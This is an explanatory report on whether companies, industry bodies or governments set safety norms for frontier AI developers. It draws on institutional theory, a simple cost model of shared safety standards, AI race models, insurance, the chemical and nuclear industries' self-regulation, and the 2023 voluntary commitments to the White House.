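# Who sets safety norms for frontier AI developers: companies, industry bodies or governments

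## Who sets the rules for AI developers, and why organisations grow alike

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Only a handful exist, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each has its own safety practices, which are the things it does, or says it does, to prevent severe harm from its models. These may include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, letting outsiders repeat the tests, reporting accidents or holding a model back. The companies' practices have grown alike in some respects but still differ a good deal in others. Anyone who wants developers to take more care, or thinks they take too much, needs to know whether the similarities come from the companies themselves, the industry around them or governments in order to know whom to press.

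One example is the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and states what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and other developers followed. No law required them to at the time. Several explanations fit this sequence. Each company may have wanted such a policy for its own reasons, or the later ones may have copied the first. Governments may have signalled that they expected one. Or perhaps anyone who builds a model that might help with a biological weapon ends up writing down when to stop. These explanations imply different things about what will happen next, for instance when a framework stands in the way of a profitable release or when governments lose interest.

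### The actors around a developer

Few of those who put pressure on an AI developer can give it orders. Most can instead withhold something it wants.

| Actor | Means of pressure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and regulators | Laws, reporting duties, fines, bans | The European Union; California |
| Government testing institutes | Tests of models, sometimes before release; published findings; advice to ministers | The UK's AI Security Institute |
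| Industry bodies | Shared guidance, conditions of membership | The Frontier Model Forum, which four companies founded in 2023 |
| Standards organisations | Written standards that laws and contracts can refer to | The International Organization for Standardization |
| Private evaluators and raters | Tests, audits, public grades | METR, a non-profit that tests AI models |
| Insurers and investors | Price or refusal of cover; capital and board seats | Liability insurers; venture funds |
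| Large customers | Conditions of purchase, loss of a contract | Banks, hospitals, ministries |
| Employees | Resignations, open letters, disclosures to the press | Safety researchers |

Only legislatures and regulators can compel every company in their territory. The others influence companies through access, money, reputation or labour, and often through each other. An insurer may ask whether its client follows a written standard, and a court deciding whether a company was negligent may look at what the company's competitors do. Governments appear in more than one row because a ministry that buys AI services has a customer's leverage as well as a lawmaker's.

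Safety norms for frontier AI developers could come from company choice, industry standards or state rules. Company choice means that a developer's management adopts a practice for its own reasons and would keep it if nobody else did. Industry standards are norms without legal force that companies work out among themselves or with evaluators, insurers, customers and professional groups. State rules are laws, credible threats of law, and the conditions that any public authority, from the European Union to a US state, attaches to its contracts and permits. Voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces, are often hard to classify because companies tend to make them when a government has asked for them.

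### Legitimacy and decoupling

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) questions what was then the usual explanation for why organisations grow alike. On that explanation, organisations have departments, rules and procedures because complicated work needs coordination, and those with better procedures win. This assumes that organisations actually follow their formal rules and structures. A generation of field studies had found that staff often broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspection was too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure does so little to control the work, there must be another reason why it spread.

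Meyer and Rowan's answer is legitimacy. In any modern society, people come to accept certain offices, programmes and procedures as the proper way of doing things, whatever the evidence about their effects. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths, even when they are true, because nobody checks them. Organisations that adopt the approved structures gain trust, money and protection when things go wrong, while those that lack them look negligent. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, once workplace safety has become a recognised concern, a company needs safety rules, a safety department and "No Smoking" signs to escape a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. In another, firms hire economists for a similar reason. If their plans fail, managers can point to the forecasts to show investors that they acted prudently, even if no one had read or believed the forecasts. A developer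 with a published safety framework has the same kind of defence after an accident.

The approved structure can get in the way of the work. General rules fit particular situations badly, and different audiences want incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find a drawback in each. An organisation can refuse to conform, but then it loses support. It can cut itself off from outsiders, but it still needs to trade with them. It can admit that its structure does not fit the work, but that destroys the legitimacy it sought. It can promise reform, but that concedes that the present structure is inadequate.

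The stable solution is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the policy on paper while daily work goes on much as before. Managers delegate awkward decisions to professionals without looking too closely, keep goals vague, and count activities instead of results. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients", as Meyer and Rowan put it, so they prefer not to dwell on cure rates. Inspection becomes a ceremony, because a serious inspection would document the gap between policy and practice. Accreditors, boards and government agencies go along with this, accepting credentials at face value because categories are easier to handle than evidence.

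Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupled organisations' displays of confidence are not fraudulent, because people who have publicly committed to a policy often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. They take no position on whether such organisations serve society better or worse overall. They predict that organisations in one industry should resemble each other in formal structure but may vary widely in what they do. For AI developers, this means that comparing published policies, the easiest kind of research to do, reveals little about how alike the companies are in practice.

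Decoupling should also be more common where a product is hard to judge. Carmakers have to keep their procedures close to their results because buyers can judge a car, whereas schools rely on confidence rather than inspection because nobody can easily judge what they produce. AI developers face both conditions. Customers find out within hours whether a model writes working code, but it is far harder to establish whether a company's precautions prevented a catastrophe, since almost always no catastrophe would have happened anyway. Meyer and Rowan's reasoning therefore suggests that policy and work will be tightly linked for capability and more loosely linked for safety.

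There is some direct evidence from AI companies, though it concerns ethics work rather than safety work. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 engineers, managers and researchers in the United States who were working on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so within the previous three years. Ethics staff often succeeded in adding review steps, documentation and reusable tools to the release process, but these procedures had much less effect on the products themselves. The staff had no authority over products, found it hard to argue from speculative harms, and depended on the support of company leaders. Their aims also clashed with those of product teams, over anything from features to launch dates. Product teams did respond to arguments that regulators would demand a change or that the change was a matter of ordinary product quality.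 Concerns that could not be presented in either way tended not to lead to changes.

The interviewees gave only their own side of the disputes they described. They also came from technology companies in general, and managers at a frontier developer may give more weight to a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons than managers at an ordinary software firm give to an ethics review. The interviews still indicate that decoupling can be partial, with some concerns changing what a company does and others only being documented. They also indicate that the prospect of a law can affect a company before the law exists, because employees use it to win internal arguments.

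### The organisational field and its three pressures

Meyer and Rowan studied what an organisation adopts from society at large. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same line of activity come to resemble one another. Their title borrows the sociologist Max Weber's image of how bureaucracy and rational calculation confine people. Weber had seen market competition as a main force behind the spread of bureaucracy. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since taken over that role and that, paradoxically, managers who rationally try to change their organisations end up making them more alike. This process is called isomorphism, from the Greek for "same shape".

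Organisations grow alike within an organisational field, which consists of the companies in one line of activity and the suppliers, customers, regulators and others that deal with them. A collection of companies gradually becomes a field as its members deal with each other more often, sort themselves into leaders and followers, and come to see themselves as engaged in a common enterprise. The table above is a rough map of the field around frontier AI. This field is young, since several of the bodies in it date only from 2023.

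DiMaggio and Powell distinguish three pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from those on whom an organisation depends, above all the state, and includes informal expectations as well as commands. A US state that requires developers to publish a safety framework or face a fine exerts coercive pressure. Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty. When nobody knows what works, copying a respected competitor takes little effort and is easy to defend, so a developer that has to decide how much danger is acceptable may adopt a rival's published threshold. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and the same idea of good work, and carry both from job to job. Safety researchers who move between developers and outside evaluators (independent bodies that test the models or check the safety practices) may bring a shared idea of what counts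 as a proper test.

The three are harder to separate in practice than on paper. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, describes a case that DiMaggio and Powell observed first-hand, the New York public television station WNET. The station depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut heavily, and its managers had reason not to offend their critics in Washington. This was indirect coercion, since no one in Washington had prescribed how the station should be organised. The station changed because of the cuts, but its new form came from consultants, who looked at its many small, autonomous departments and recommended a top-down structure like those of other broadcasters. WNET ended up resembling them. Firms that advise or test several AI developers could likewise carry one company's procedures to the next.

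DiMaggio and Powell offered hypotheses for others to test about when organisations grow most alike. Organisations should become more similar the more they depend on the same source of money or other vital resources, and the more business they do with the state. The same should happen where goals are ambiguous and the technology is poorly understood, because organisations that don't know what works copy others. Shared training, active professional associations and constant contact between a field's members should also make organisations more alike.

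Frontier AI meets nearly all of these conditions. A few suppliers provide the chips and computing capacity, there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, and the researchers come from the same graduate programmes and change employers often. The hypotheses therefore predict a great deal of conformity, so finding some only weakly confirms them. Lasting differences are more informative because they show where the pressures to conform stop having an effect. The theory also doesn't imply that conformity leads to greater care. An unsure developer can copy a competitor's retreat from a promise as readily as it copied the promise, and investors on whom all the companies depend may reward speed.

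Beckert (2010) argues that the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell list can also support divergence between organisations, and objects that sociologists in this tradition have focused only on convergence. In AI, if two governments with opposite demands each coerced the developers on their own territory, two sets of practices would result. Conformity within each country would therefore not show that developers were converging worldwide.

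### Whether organisations only conform

Critics have long complained that institutional theory makes organisations too passive, as if they simply yield to pressure. *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), by the organisational scholar Christine Oliver, helps answer this criticism. It sets out five ways an organisation can respond to institutional pressure, from the most passive to the most active: acquiesce, compromise, avoid, defy or manipulate.

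Suppose a government asks a developer to let an outside evaluator test every new model before release. A developer that acquiesces hands over the model and waits for the result. One that compromises bargains, perhaps for a shorter test or a right to comment on the findings. One that avoids the request could give the evaluator access too late to affect the release, or call the new model an update so that the request does not cover it. A defiant developer releases the model untested and says publicly that the request was mistaken. One that manipulates tries to influence the source of the pressure by funding the evaluator, hiring its staff, or getting a seat on the committee that decides what the test contains.

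Oliver also proposed conditions that make each response more likely, grouped by the reasons for the pressure, its source, its content, how it is enforced and the setting. An organisation complies most readily when it expects to gain standing or profit, depends on whoever makes the demand, and faces no conflicting demands. Compliance is also more likely when the demand suits the organisation's existing goals and leaves it some discretion, when the law penalises refusal, and when the organisation knows that most of its peers have already complied. Uncertainty and close ties to other organisations also make compliance more likely. Without these conditions, organisations are more likely to resist, and to do so more actively. A smaller developer that needs a government contract has plenty of reason to comply, but a wealthy one with a choice of investors and countries has little reason to accept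 a request that would delay a release and that no law backs.

Oliver's five responses answer the charge that the theory treats organisations as passive, but one of them will fit whatever a company does. The theory therefore explains behaviour only if one states the conditions for each response before looking at what the company did. Meyer and Rowan had already rejected the picture of organisations that merely submit. They point out that car makers try to influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car and the court rulings on when a maker is liable, after which rivals have to compete under rules that the established companies helped to write. Oliver adds that decoupling can also be a tactic. A company may deliberately keep its policy apart from its work, which her scheme counts as avoidance.

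Manipulation makes it considerably harder to say who sets the norms. A legislature may pass a law that every developer obeys, but the text of that law may have started as one developer's internal policy. It is then correct to say both that the company chose the norm and that the state imposed it, because these describe different stages.

### Whether a common problem is explanation enough

A simpler explanation than the sociological one is that companies grow alike because they face the same technical problem and find the same solution. Every airline inspects its engines, for example, and imitation isn't needed to explain why. Developers whose models may help an intruder break into computer networks will want to know how much the models help, so they will test them. On this view, the first safety frameworks are similar because the models are similar.

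Meyer and Rowan discuss an explanation of this type, in which organisations match their surroundings because they have to manage the same practical dependencies, and concede that it is not entirely inconsistent with their own. An organisation can solve real problems and imitate approved forms at the same time. If companies are responding to a shared problem, they should adopt similar activities, each at roughly the time its models become capable enough to raise the problem, and describe them in their own words. Evidence of imitation would be similarities that the problem does not require, such as the same number of risk levels, the same phrases and the same omissions.

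In AI safety, the technical account explains the general practice of testing well but the particulars less well. There are many ways to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable help with a cyberattack, and at present there are no accident statistics like those airlines have to show which is better. The account also leaves out money. Two companies that face the same problem may not both pay to solve it, particularly if one can take the customers whom the other's caution drives away.

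### Five questions for each case

A single practice can have several causes. The companies' own explanations do little to identify them, because managers will speak of responsibility whether they copied a rival or acted on principle. Five questions about observable events are more useful for identifying the causes.

1. Did the practice come before the rule? A practice that a company followed well before any legislature took an interest points to company choice or, if its competitors already had the practice, to an industry standard. One that appears only with the law points to state rules. The date to compare is the one on which a law became likely, which may be years before it takes effect; the staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were already using the prospect of regulation as an argument. Where the practice does come first, it may itself be the origin of the rule, and the state's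 contribution is then to extend one company's choice to everyone else.

2. Do developers outside the rule behave differently? Laws have size thresholds and borders, and voluntary commitments have companies that did not sign. If the companies outside do much the same as those inside, the rule probably added little, and an industry standard or a shared technical problem explains more. A clear difference favours state rules or, where the rule is a private one, the body that issued it. The comparison is rarely clean. A developer may follow the strictest rule everywhere because running two procedures is a nuisance, which hides the effect of the law, and companies below a size threshold differ from the large ones in much besides their legal duties.

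3. Whose wording did the others copy? Borrowed definitions and thresholds leave a trail. Phrases that travel from one company's policy into those of its rivals suggest an industry standard in the making, and company policies that repeat the language of a statute suggest state rules. If the statute repeats the language of a company's policy, then that company set the norm, whoever enforces it now. Wording is good evidence of where a text came from. It is no evidence at all that anyone acts on the text, as the work on decoupling should make plain.

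4. Does the practice hold when it is costly? Most practices survive when they cost nothing. The informative moments are those at which a test result would delay a release, or a promise would lose a contract to a competitor. A developer that bears the cost alone, with no penalty in prospect, gives the best evidence there is for company choice. If it holds firm only as long as its rivals do, the industry standard is doing the work, and if it holds firm only where a regulator can punish it, state rules are. A practice that gives way at the first real cost was probably decoupled from the start. To answer this question one needs to know what the company did, and the policy document will not tell.

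5. What happens when the pressure ends? Governments change, legislatures repeal laws, customers stop asking, and industry bodies lose members. If the practice lapses soon afterwards, whoever had been exerting the pressure was also holding the practice in place. If it continues, company choice is the natural reading, though a practice can also outlive its cause because staff have built their routines around it and nobody has troubled to stop. To tell habit from conviction one has to wait until keeping the practice becomes expensive.

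## When competitors will keep a costly common standard

A company pays the full cost of its own precautions but bears only part of the harm from an accident. If one developer's AI model caused a disaster, customers, investors and politicians would probably trust the other developers less too. Every company therefore benefits when its competitors are careful, but has a reason to spend less on its own precautions. A simple model of these incentives helps show when companies will keep to a common safety standard.

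### One safety step, with numbers

Suppose that a safety step, such as an extra round of testing before release, costs a company c and lowers its chance of a serious accident by d. An accident costs the company L directly, through damages, repairs and lost customers. It also costs the whole industry R in lost trust, which n companies share equally. A company acting alone counts only its own losses, so it takes the step if

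c ≤ d(L + R/n).

For the industry together the whole of R matters, so the step pays if

c ≤ d(L + R).

In an invented example, c = $50 million, d = 0.01 (one percentage point), L = $2 billion, R = $5 billion and n = 5. The step is worth 0.01 × ($2 billion + $1 billion) = $30 million to a company acting alone, which is less than it costs, and 0.01 × ($2 billion + $5 billion) = $70 million to the industry, which is more. All five companies would be better off if all of them took the step, but none will take it unless skipping it carries an expected penalty (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it) of at least $20 million. The penalty can be a fine or the money lost with a contract or a place in an industry body.

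The table gives one company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with a situation in which nobody takes the step.

| | The other four take the step | None of the others takes it |
|---|---|---|
| The company takes the step | +20 | −20 |
| The company skips it | +40 | 0 |

A company does best if it skips the step while the other four take it, because it spends nothing and each of the four still spares it $10 million in expected loss of trust. A standard can survive one such free-rider, since the four companies that comply still come out $10 million ahead each. But each of them would also gain the same $20 million by no longer complying.

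If the industry has only two companies, each bears half of the lost trust. The step is then worth $45 million to a company acting alone, and the gap shrinks to $5 million. A few developers should therefore find a common standard easier to keep than many would.

Now suppose that a close rival would take customers during any delay, raising the cost of the step to $90 million. The step is worth only $70 million to the whole industry, so even a perfectly enforced agreement would leave its members worse off. (If the agreement also bound the rival, some of the extra cost would disappear, because no company would gain customers from another's delay.) At a cost of $90 million, the step is justified only under a rule that also counts harm to the public. With the same d, the step would be worth at least $90 million to society only if an accident did at least $2 billion of harm to outsiders that the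 companies don't pay for.

The size of the fine matters a great deal. A fine of $3 million, roughly the scale that US state laws on frontier AI use, would leave $17 million of the original $20 million gap even if every offender paid it. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. A one-in-sixty chance of that fine is an expected penalty of $20 million. At the higher cost of $90 million, a company acting alone would need an expected penalty of $60 million to keep to the standard, which is a one-in-twenty chance of the $1.2 billion fine.

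The model treats d, the reduction in the chance of a disaster, as known, although nobody can measure it for a round of testing. If managers believe the true figure is half a percentage point, they will value the step at only $35 million to the industry and can reject a $50 million standard in good faith. The model also spreads the loss of trust evenly, although a company with a reputation for care might pick up customers from the company that had the accident. It assumes companies can pay for the accidents they cause, but a start-up with only $1 billion to lose would value the step at $10 million, not $30 million, because bankruptcy caps its losses. Finally, it leaves out managers and staff who would accept a loss to avoid hurting people.

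### Trust and repetition

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, analyses the same problem with a general version of the table above. It treats safety as a collective action problem, in which companies would all prefer a more careful industry but each expects to gain by being less careful. In the model above, this happens only when the safety step costs between $30 million and $70 million. Below that range companies take the step anyway, and above it they have no common interest in a standard.

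Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it is confident that others will, everyone gains a lot from mutual care, it loses little by being careful alone, it gains little by exploiting others' care, and everyone would suffer badly from general carelessness. The first condition has no effect in the table, where a company is $20 million better off skipping the step whatever the others do. So trust between the heads of the companies would not be enough to sustain the standard in a single round.

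Self-interest can be enough to keep competitors to a costly standard when they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose five companies all comply until one is seen to break the standard, after which none does. A company gains $20 million in every round that it and the others comply, while one that breaks the standard gains $40 million once and nothing afterwards. Compliance then pays if the company gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. This works only if companies can see whether their competitors comply and care enough about future rounds. Askell and colleagues point out that very fast progress in AI would make the situation more like a single round, in which retaliation comes too late.

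They also consider why drug companies do not all cut corners on safety, since those companies gain from being first to market too. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits, self-regulation and customers already make drug companies bear much of the harm they cause. AI developers face weaker versions of these pressures, so L in the model is too small. Buyers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe an AI model is, and many of the victims of an accident would be neither customers nor shareholders.

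### Races in which caution costs the lead

The cost of a safety step depends partly on how close the competitors are, which the model takes as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this in its own model, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

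If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1, which is full safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When µ is 2, meaning skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution, and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

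| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous in all three rows, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because the winner will probably be skilled enough not to gamble. Less enmity always makes the race safer. Halving it among five ignorant teams cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

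Knowing each other's capabilities tends to make competing teams more dangerous, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. This complicates an industry standard. Companies need to observe each other's precautions to enforce it, but they may race harder if they also observe each other's progress. An outside evaluator could reveal precautions without revealing progress by reporting only whether a company had done its tests.

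The race model depends heavily on its assumption of a single finish line. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and they note that later entrants to a market often do better than the first. If being first is worth little, a developer loses little by delaying and is less tempted to cut corners. The percentages should not be read as forecasts, but even if there can be several winners, a developer with a narrower lead stands to lose more by being cautious.

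### Insurance as a channel for standards

An insurer that has to pay for accidents benefits when its clients take precautions. It can inspect clients, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover those that do not meet a written standard. Insurers can also share the cost of safety research. Car insurers in the United States, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

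*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurance could regulate frontier AI. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research. Insurance weakens the incentive to be careful because someone else will pay, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. The record is mixed. Critics of the idea have found some insurers that underpriced risks to win business and others that encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

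In the model, insurance helps most directly with companies that could not pay for an accident. If the start-up with $1 billion to lose had to insure against the full $2 billion, and the insurer lowered its premium for taking the step, the step would again be worth $30 million to it. The lower premium would account for $20 million of that, and the start-up's own share of the lost trust for the other $10 million. That is still less than the $50 million cost, because an ordinary liability policy does not cover the trust that competitors lose. Trout's proposal is therefore more demanding. Governments would require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Because the members would pay for each other's disasters, they would have reason to police each other, and the mutual could refuse to cover a developer that ignored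 its standards.

Trout doubts that such a mutual will form by itself. Companies that could not pay for a catastrophe have little reason to insure against one, and overconfident founders buy too little insurance. Existing AI insurance policies cover small and medium-sized accidents that affect customers, but not the rare disasters for which a common standard would matter most.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

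Two older industries adopted common standards after accidents damaged the reputation of all their members. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust.

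The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff but did not limit their pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

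In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this gentle pressure worked. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to follow 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. They then checked whether the 130 to 160 companies in the programme reduced their emissions faster than the rest.

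In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. The second analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it cannot establish whether membership did harm. The evidence that the programme brought no advantage is firmer. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by almost half over the decade, which the programme's supporters could easily have mistaken for proof that it worked.

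Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, as were those that did most of their business in chemicals. The cost model predicts this if the loss of trust falls unequally on companies. A company that would bear 60% of that loss, instead of a fifth, would value the step at $50 million and could take it alone. King and Lenox give Du Pont as an example of a company with so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gains from joining regardless of what others do. But companies that polluted more than their sector's average were also more likely to join. Membership may have offered them what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", since it made them look like everyone else and gave them a defence against charges of negligence. This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, but here emissions data can be compared with the policy.

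The study measured toxic emissions, but not accidents or the other matters the codes covered. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, or had fewer easy improvements left to make. The study's criticism was still influential. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the industry had added outside checks and a way of disciplining members, and that newer research suggested these changes had helped. King is partly assessing the influence of his own work, but we would expect this sequence if the codes' weakness had been the lack of a penalty.

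### Nuclear operators and INPO

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. Rees gave the first detailed account of this self-regulation in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it a success. The title echoes a speech by the head of the utility Detroit Edison, who told his fellow chief executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another accident anywhere might close every reactor in the country, because electricity can come from other sources.

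INPO relies mainly on peer pressure. Its inspectors' grades matter because executives do not want to look bad in front of the heads of other utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, reinforces this pressure because it can withdraw a plant's licence. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission then ordered a shutdown. Trout, drawing on Rees, adds that INPO gave the Commission damaging information that led to the dismissal of one plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer.

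Insurance also backs INPO's standards. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner money even if the regulator never intervenes. Insurance alone had not been enough before Three Mile Island. A conventional insurer already covered operators against claims from the public, and a 1975 law made them share the cost of one another's largest accidents. But they would pay into that shared scheme only after a disaster, so they had no regular bill to remind them of the risk.

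*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) calls INPO a major factor in the industry's improvement. It reports no major nuclear accident in the United States since Three Mile Island. Reactors also produced about 91% of their maximum possible output in 2010, up from less than 50% in the early 1970s. These figures are weaker evidence than the chemical data because every operator belongs to INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison, and output was already rising before INPO existed. Government rules also limited what plant owners could earn, so cutting corners brought them less profit than it would in an ordinary market.

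### Why the threat of law matters

King compared several industries and concluded that self-regulation works best when companies believe the state will act if they do not. The successful programmes had impartial checks and some means of punishing members. A trade association often cannot punish a competitor itself without running into antitrust law, so it relies on the power of the state or of outside campaigners. Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, may have done better than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme because it had an agreement with a regulator that could monitor and punish.

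A threat against the whole industry can give companies a reason to write a standard without giving each one enough reason to keep it. Suppose that an accident would provoke a harsh new law costing the five companies another $5 billion between them. R then rises to $10 billion, and the step becomes worth $120 million to the industry but only $40 million to a company acting alone. The companies now have a much stronger reason to write a standard, but taking the step still costs each company $10 million more than it gains, and the gap between the step's value to the industry and its value to one company has grown. Threatening the industry as a whole would make every company comply only if R reached $15 billion. An expected penalty of $20 million on any company that skipped the step would make them all comply immediately.

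This may help explain why the chemical companies wrote so many codes but followed them so unevenly. Public anger and the prospect of new regulation threatened them all, but a member that neglected the codes had little to fear individually. A nuclear operator faced an individual threat as well as a shared one, because INPO could report it to a regulator that already had the power to close its plant.

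Whether companies support a voluntary standard also depends on what laws they expect. If they expect a strict law whatever they do, a voluntary standard cannot prevent it, though they might still adopt one to influence the law's text, which Oliver would call manipulation. If they are sure that no law will come, they can ignore the threat. Trout cites Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees's argument that the nuclear scheme needs a continuing threat of more regulation to survive long after the accident that started it.

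Comparing the two industries cannot show how much of INPO's success came from the regulator, because the nuclear industry also had fewer companies, a mutual insurer and limits on profits. Frontier AI also has few companies, but it has no such limits on profits. A developer that releases first can keep whatever it earns, so holding it to a common standard may take a larger penalty than the one that worked for a nuclear utility.

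## The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the same eight promises to the White House about how they would test, protect and describe their models. There was no penalty for breaking them. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as Reuters reported in *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*.

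| Commitment | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts try to make new models do harm, covering weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias |
| 2. Information sharing | To work towards telling other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities, and to join a forum that develops shared standards |
| 3. Security of model weights | To guard the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) against hackers and disloyal staff |
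| 4. Outside reports of flaws | To reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses |
| 5. Marking AI content | To develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-made sound and images |
| 6. Public reporting | To publish each major new model's abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests |
| 7. Research on social harm | To study bias and privacy, protect children and empower safety teams |
| 8. Social benefits | To support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and public education about AI |

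President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They included no fines, inspectors or deadlines. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

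The administration presented the promises as a stopgap. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, July 2023) describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Like the chemical companies, the signatories faced a threat of legislation as a group, but none faced a legal threat individually.

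The July promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant at the time of each release, a company that always trailed the leader would never have had to test a model under these promises. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), fixed this for the second group of companies by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. But it loosened the testing duty by requiring these companies to examine each danger only "where relevant" to the model's capabilities and use.

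### Thirty yes-or-no indicators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how much public evidence all 16 companies had provided that they kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the text that a company either satisfied or did not. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. To find this evidence, they read company documents and ran a standard query for each company and indicator through an AI search service, then checked the results by hand.

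Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The agreement is weaker than that figure suggests, because two people awarding half the points at random would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises don't define what counts as meeting them, such as what qualifies as "protecting children".

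OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. In the full table of scores, the companies earned 256 of 480 points, an average of 53.3%. The study exists as a long preprint and a shorter version that Wang and colleagues published in the proceedings of a 2025 AI ethics conference. Both versions give the 53.3% average in the main text, but summaries of the study report different averages because the preprint's abstract gives 52% and the shorter version's abstract gives 54%.

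The scores for the security of model weights, the lowest for any commitment, show a similar discrepancy. The average is 17% in both abstracts, with 11 companies at zero, but 22.9% in the main text. Palantir appears to account for the difference. The researchers judged that it does not develop frontier models and gave it all three points by default in the detailed table, but the 17% figure fits only if it gets none.

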